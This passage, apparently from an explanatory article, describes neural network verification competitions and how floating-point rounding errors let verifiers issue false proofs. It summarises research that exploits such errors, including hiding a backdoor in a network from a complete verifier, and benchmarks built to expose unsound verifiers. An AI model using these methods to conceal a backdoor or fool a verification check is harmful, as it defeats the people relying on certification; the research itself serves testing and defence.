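for h between 0.6 and 1. In exact arithmetic the result is h, so a verifier can correctly prove that it exceeds 0.5. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the running network outputs 0.

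Researchers have used such errors to attack verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims on ordinary trained networks. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. Very small changes to the network's weights defeated their attack, but they expected that others were possible.

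These attacks matter most when someone, such as a supplier who must certify a network, has a reason to deceive the verifier. VNN-COMP's ordinary benchmarks do not test for such deception.

*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, addresses the wider problem of undetected false proofs. They train networks to misclassify chosen inputs while keeping those inputs hard for ordinary attacks to find. They know a counterexample exists, so any reported proof must be wrong, whether because of rounding or a programming mistake. The resulting benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

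The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the competition's version of SoundnessBench, but its own tool lost points on that benchmark in 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered 59 of 60 instances correctly and Vibecheck answered 53, but a penalty reduced alpha-beta-CROWN's score to 83.0, while Vibecheck scored 100. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and scored zero.

Even here, the rules rely on competing tools to find the counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using known answers as the ground truth. A longer-term aim is to require a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate program could check.

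### What floating-point soundness is worth

A proof earns 10 points whether or not the tool guards its bounds against rounding errors, as ERAN does. The rules reward this protection only indirectly, because it may help a tool avoid penalties. That benefit has been small. Alpha-beta-CROWN used ordinary arithmetic and had at most one wrong or missing answer in each of the four editions listed above, and the reports do not attribute any of these to rounding.

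ERAN's disadvantage was larger because its protected arithmetic was much slower. In 2021 this could make it lose speed points and run out of time on some proofs. Since 2023 speed has mattered only for meeting the time limit, so a slower tool loses nothing on easy instances but can still miss proofs on hard ones.

The same trade-off applies to PyRAT. Its move to a GPU machine in 2026 lets it analyse large networks faster, but any proof it computes on the GPU is not protected against rounding errors.
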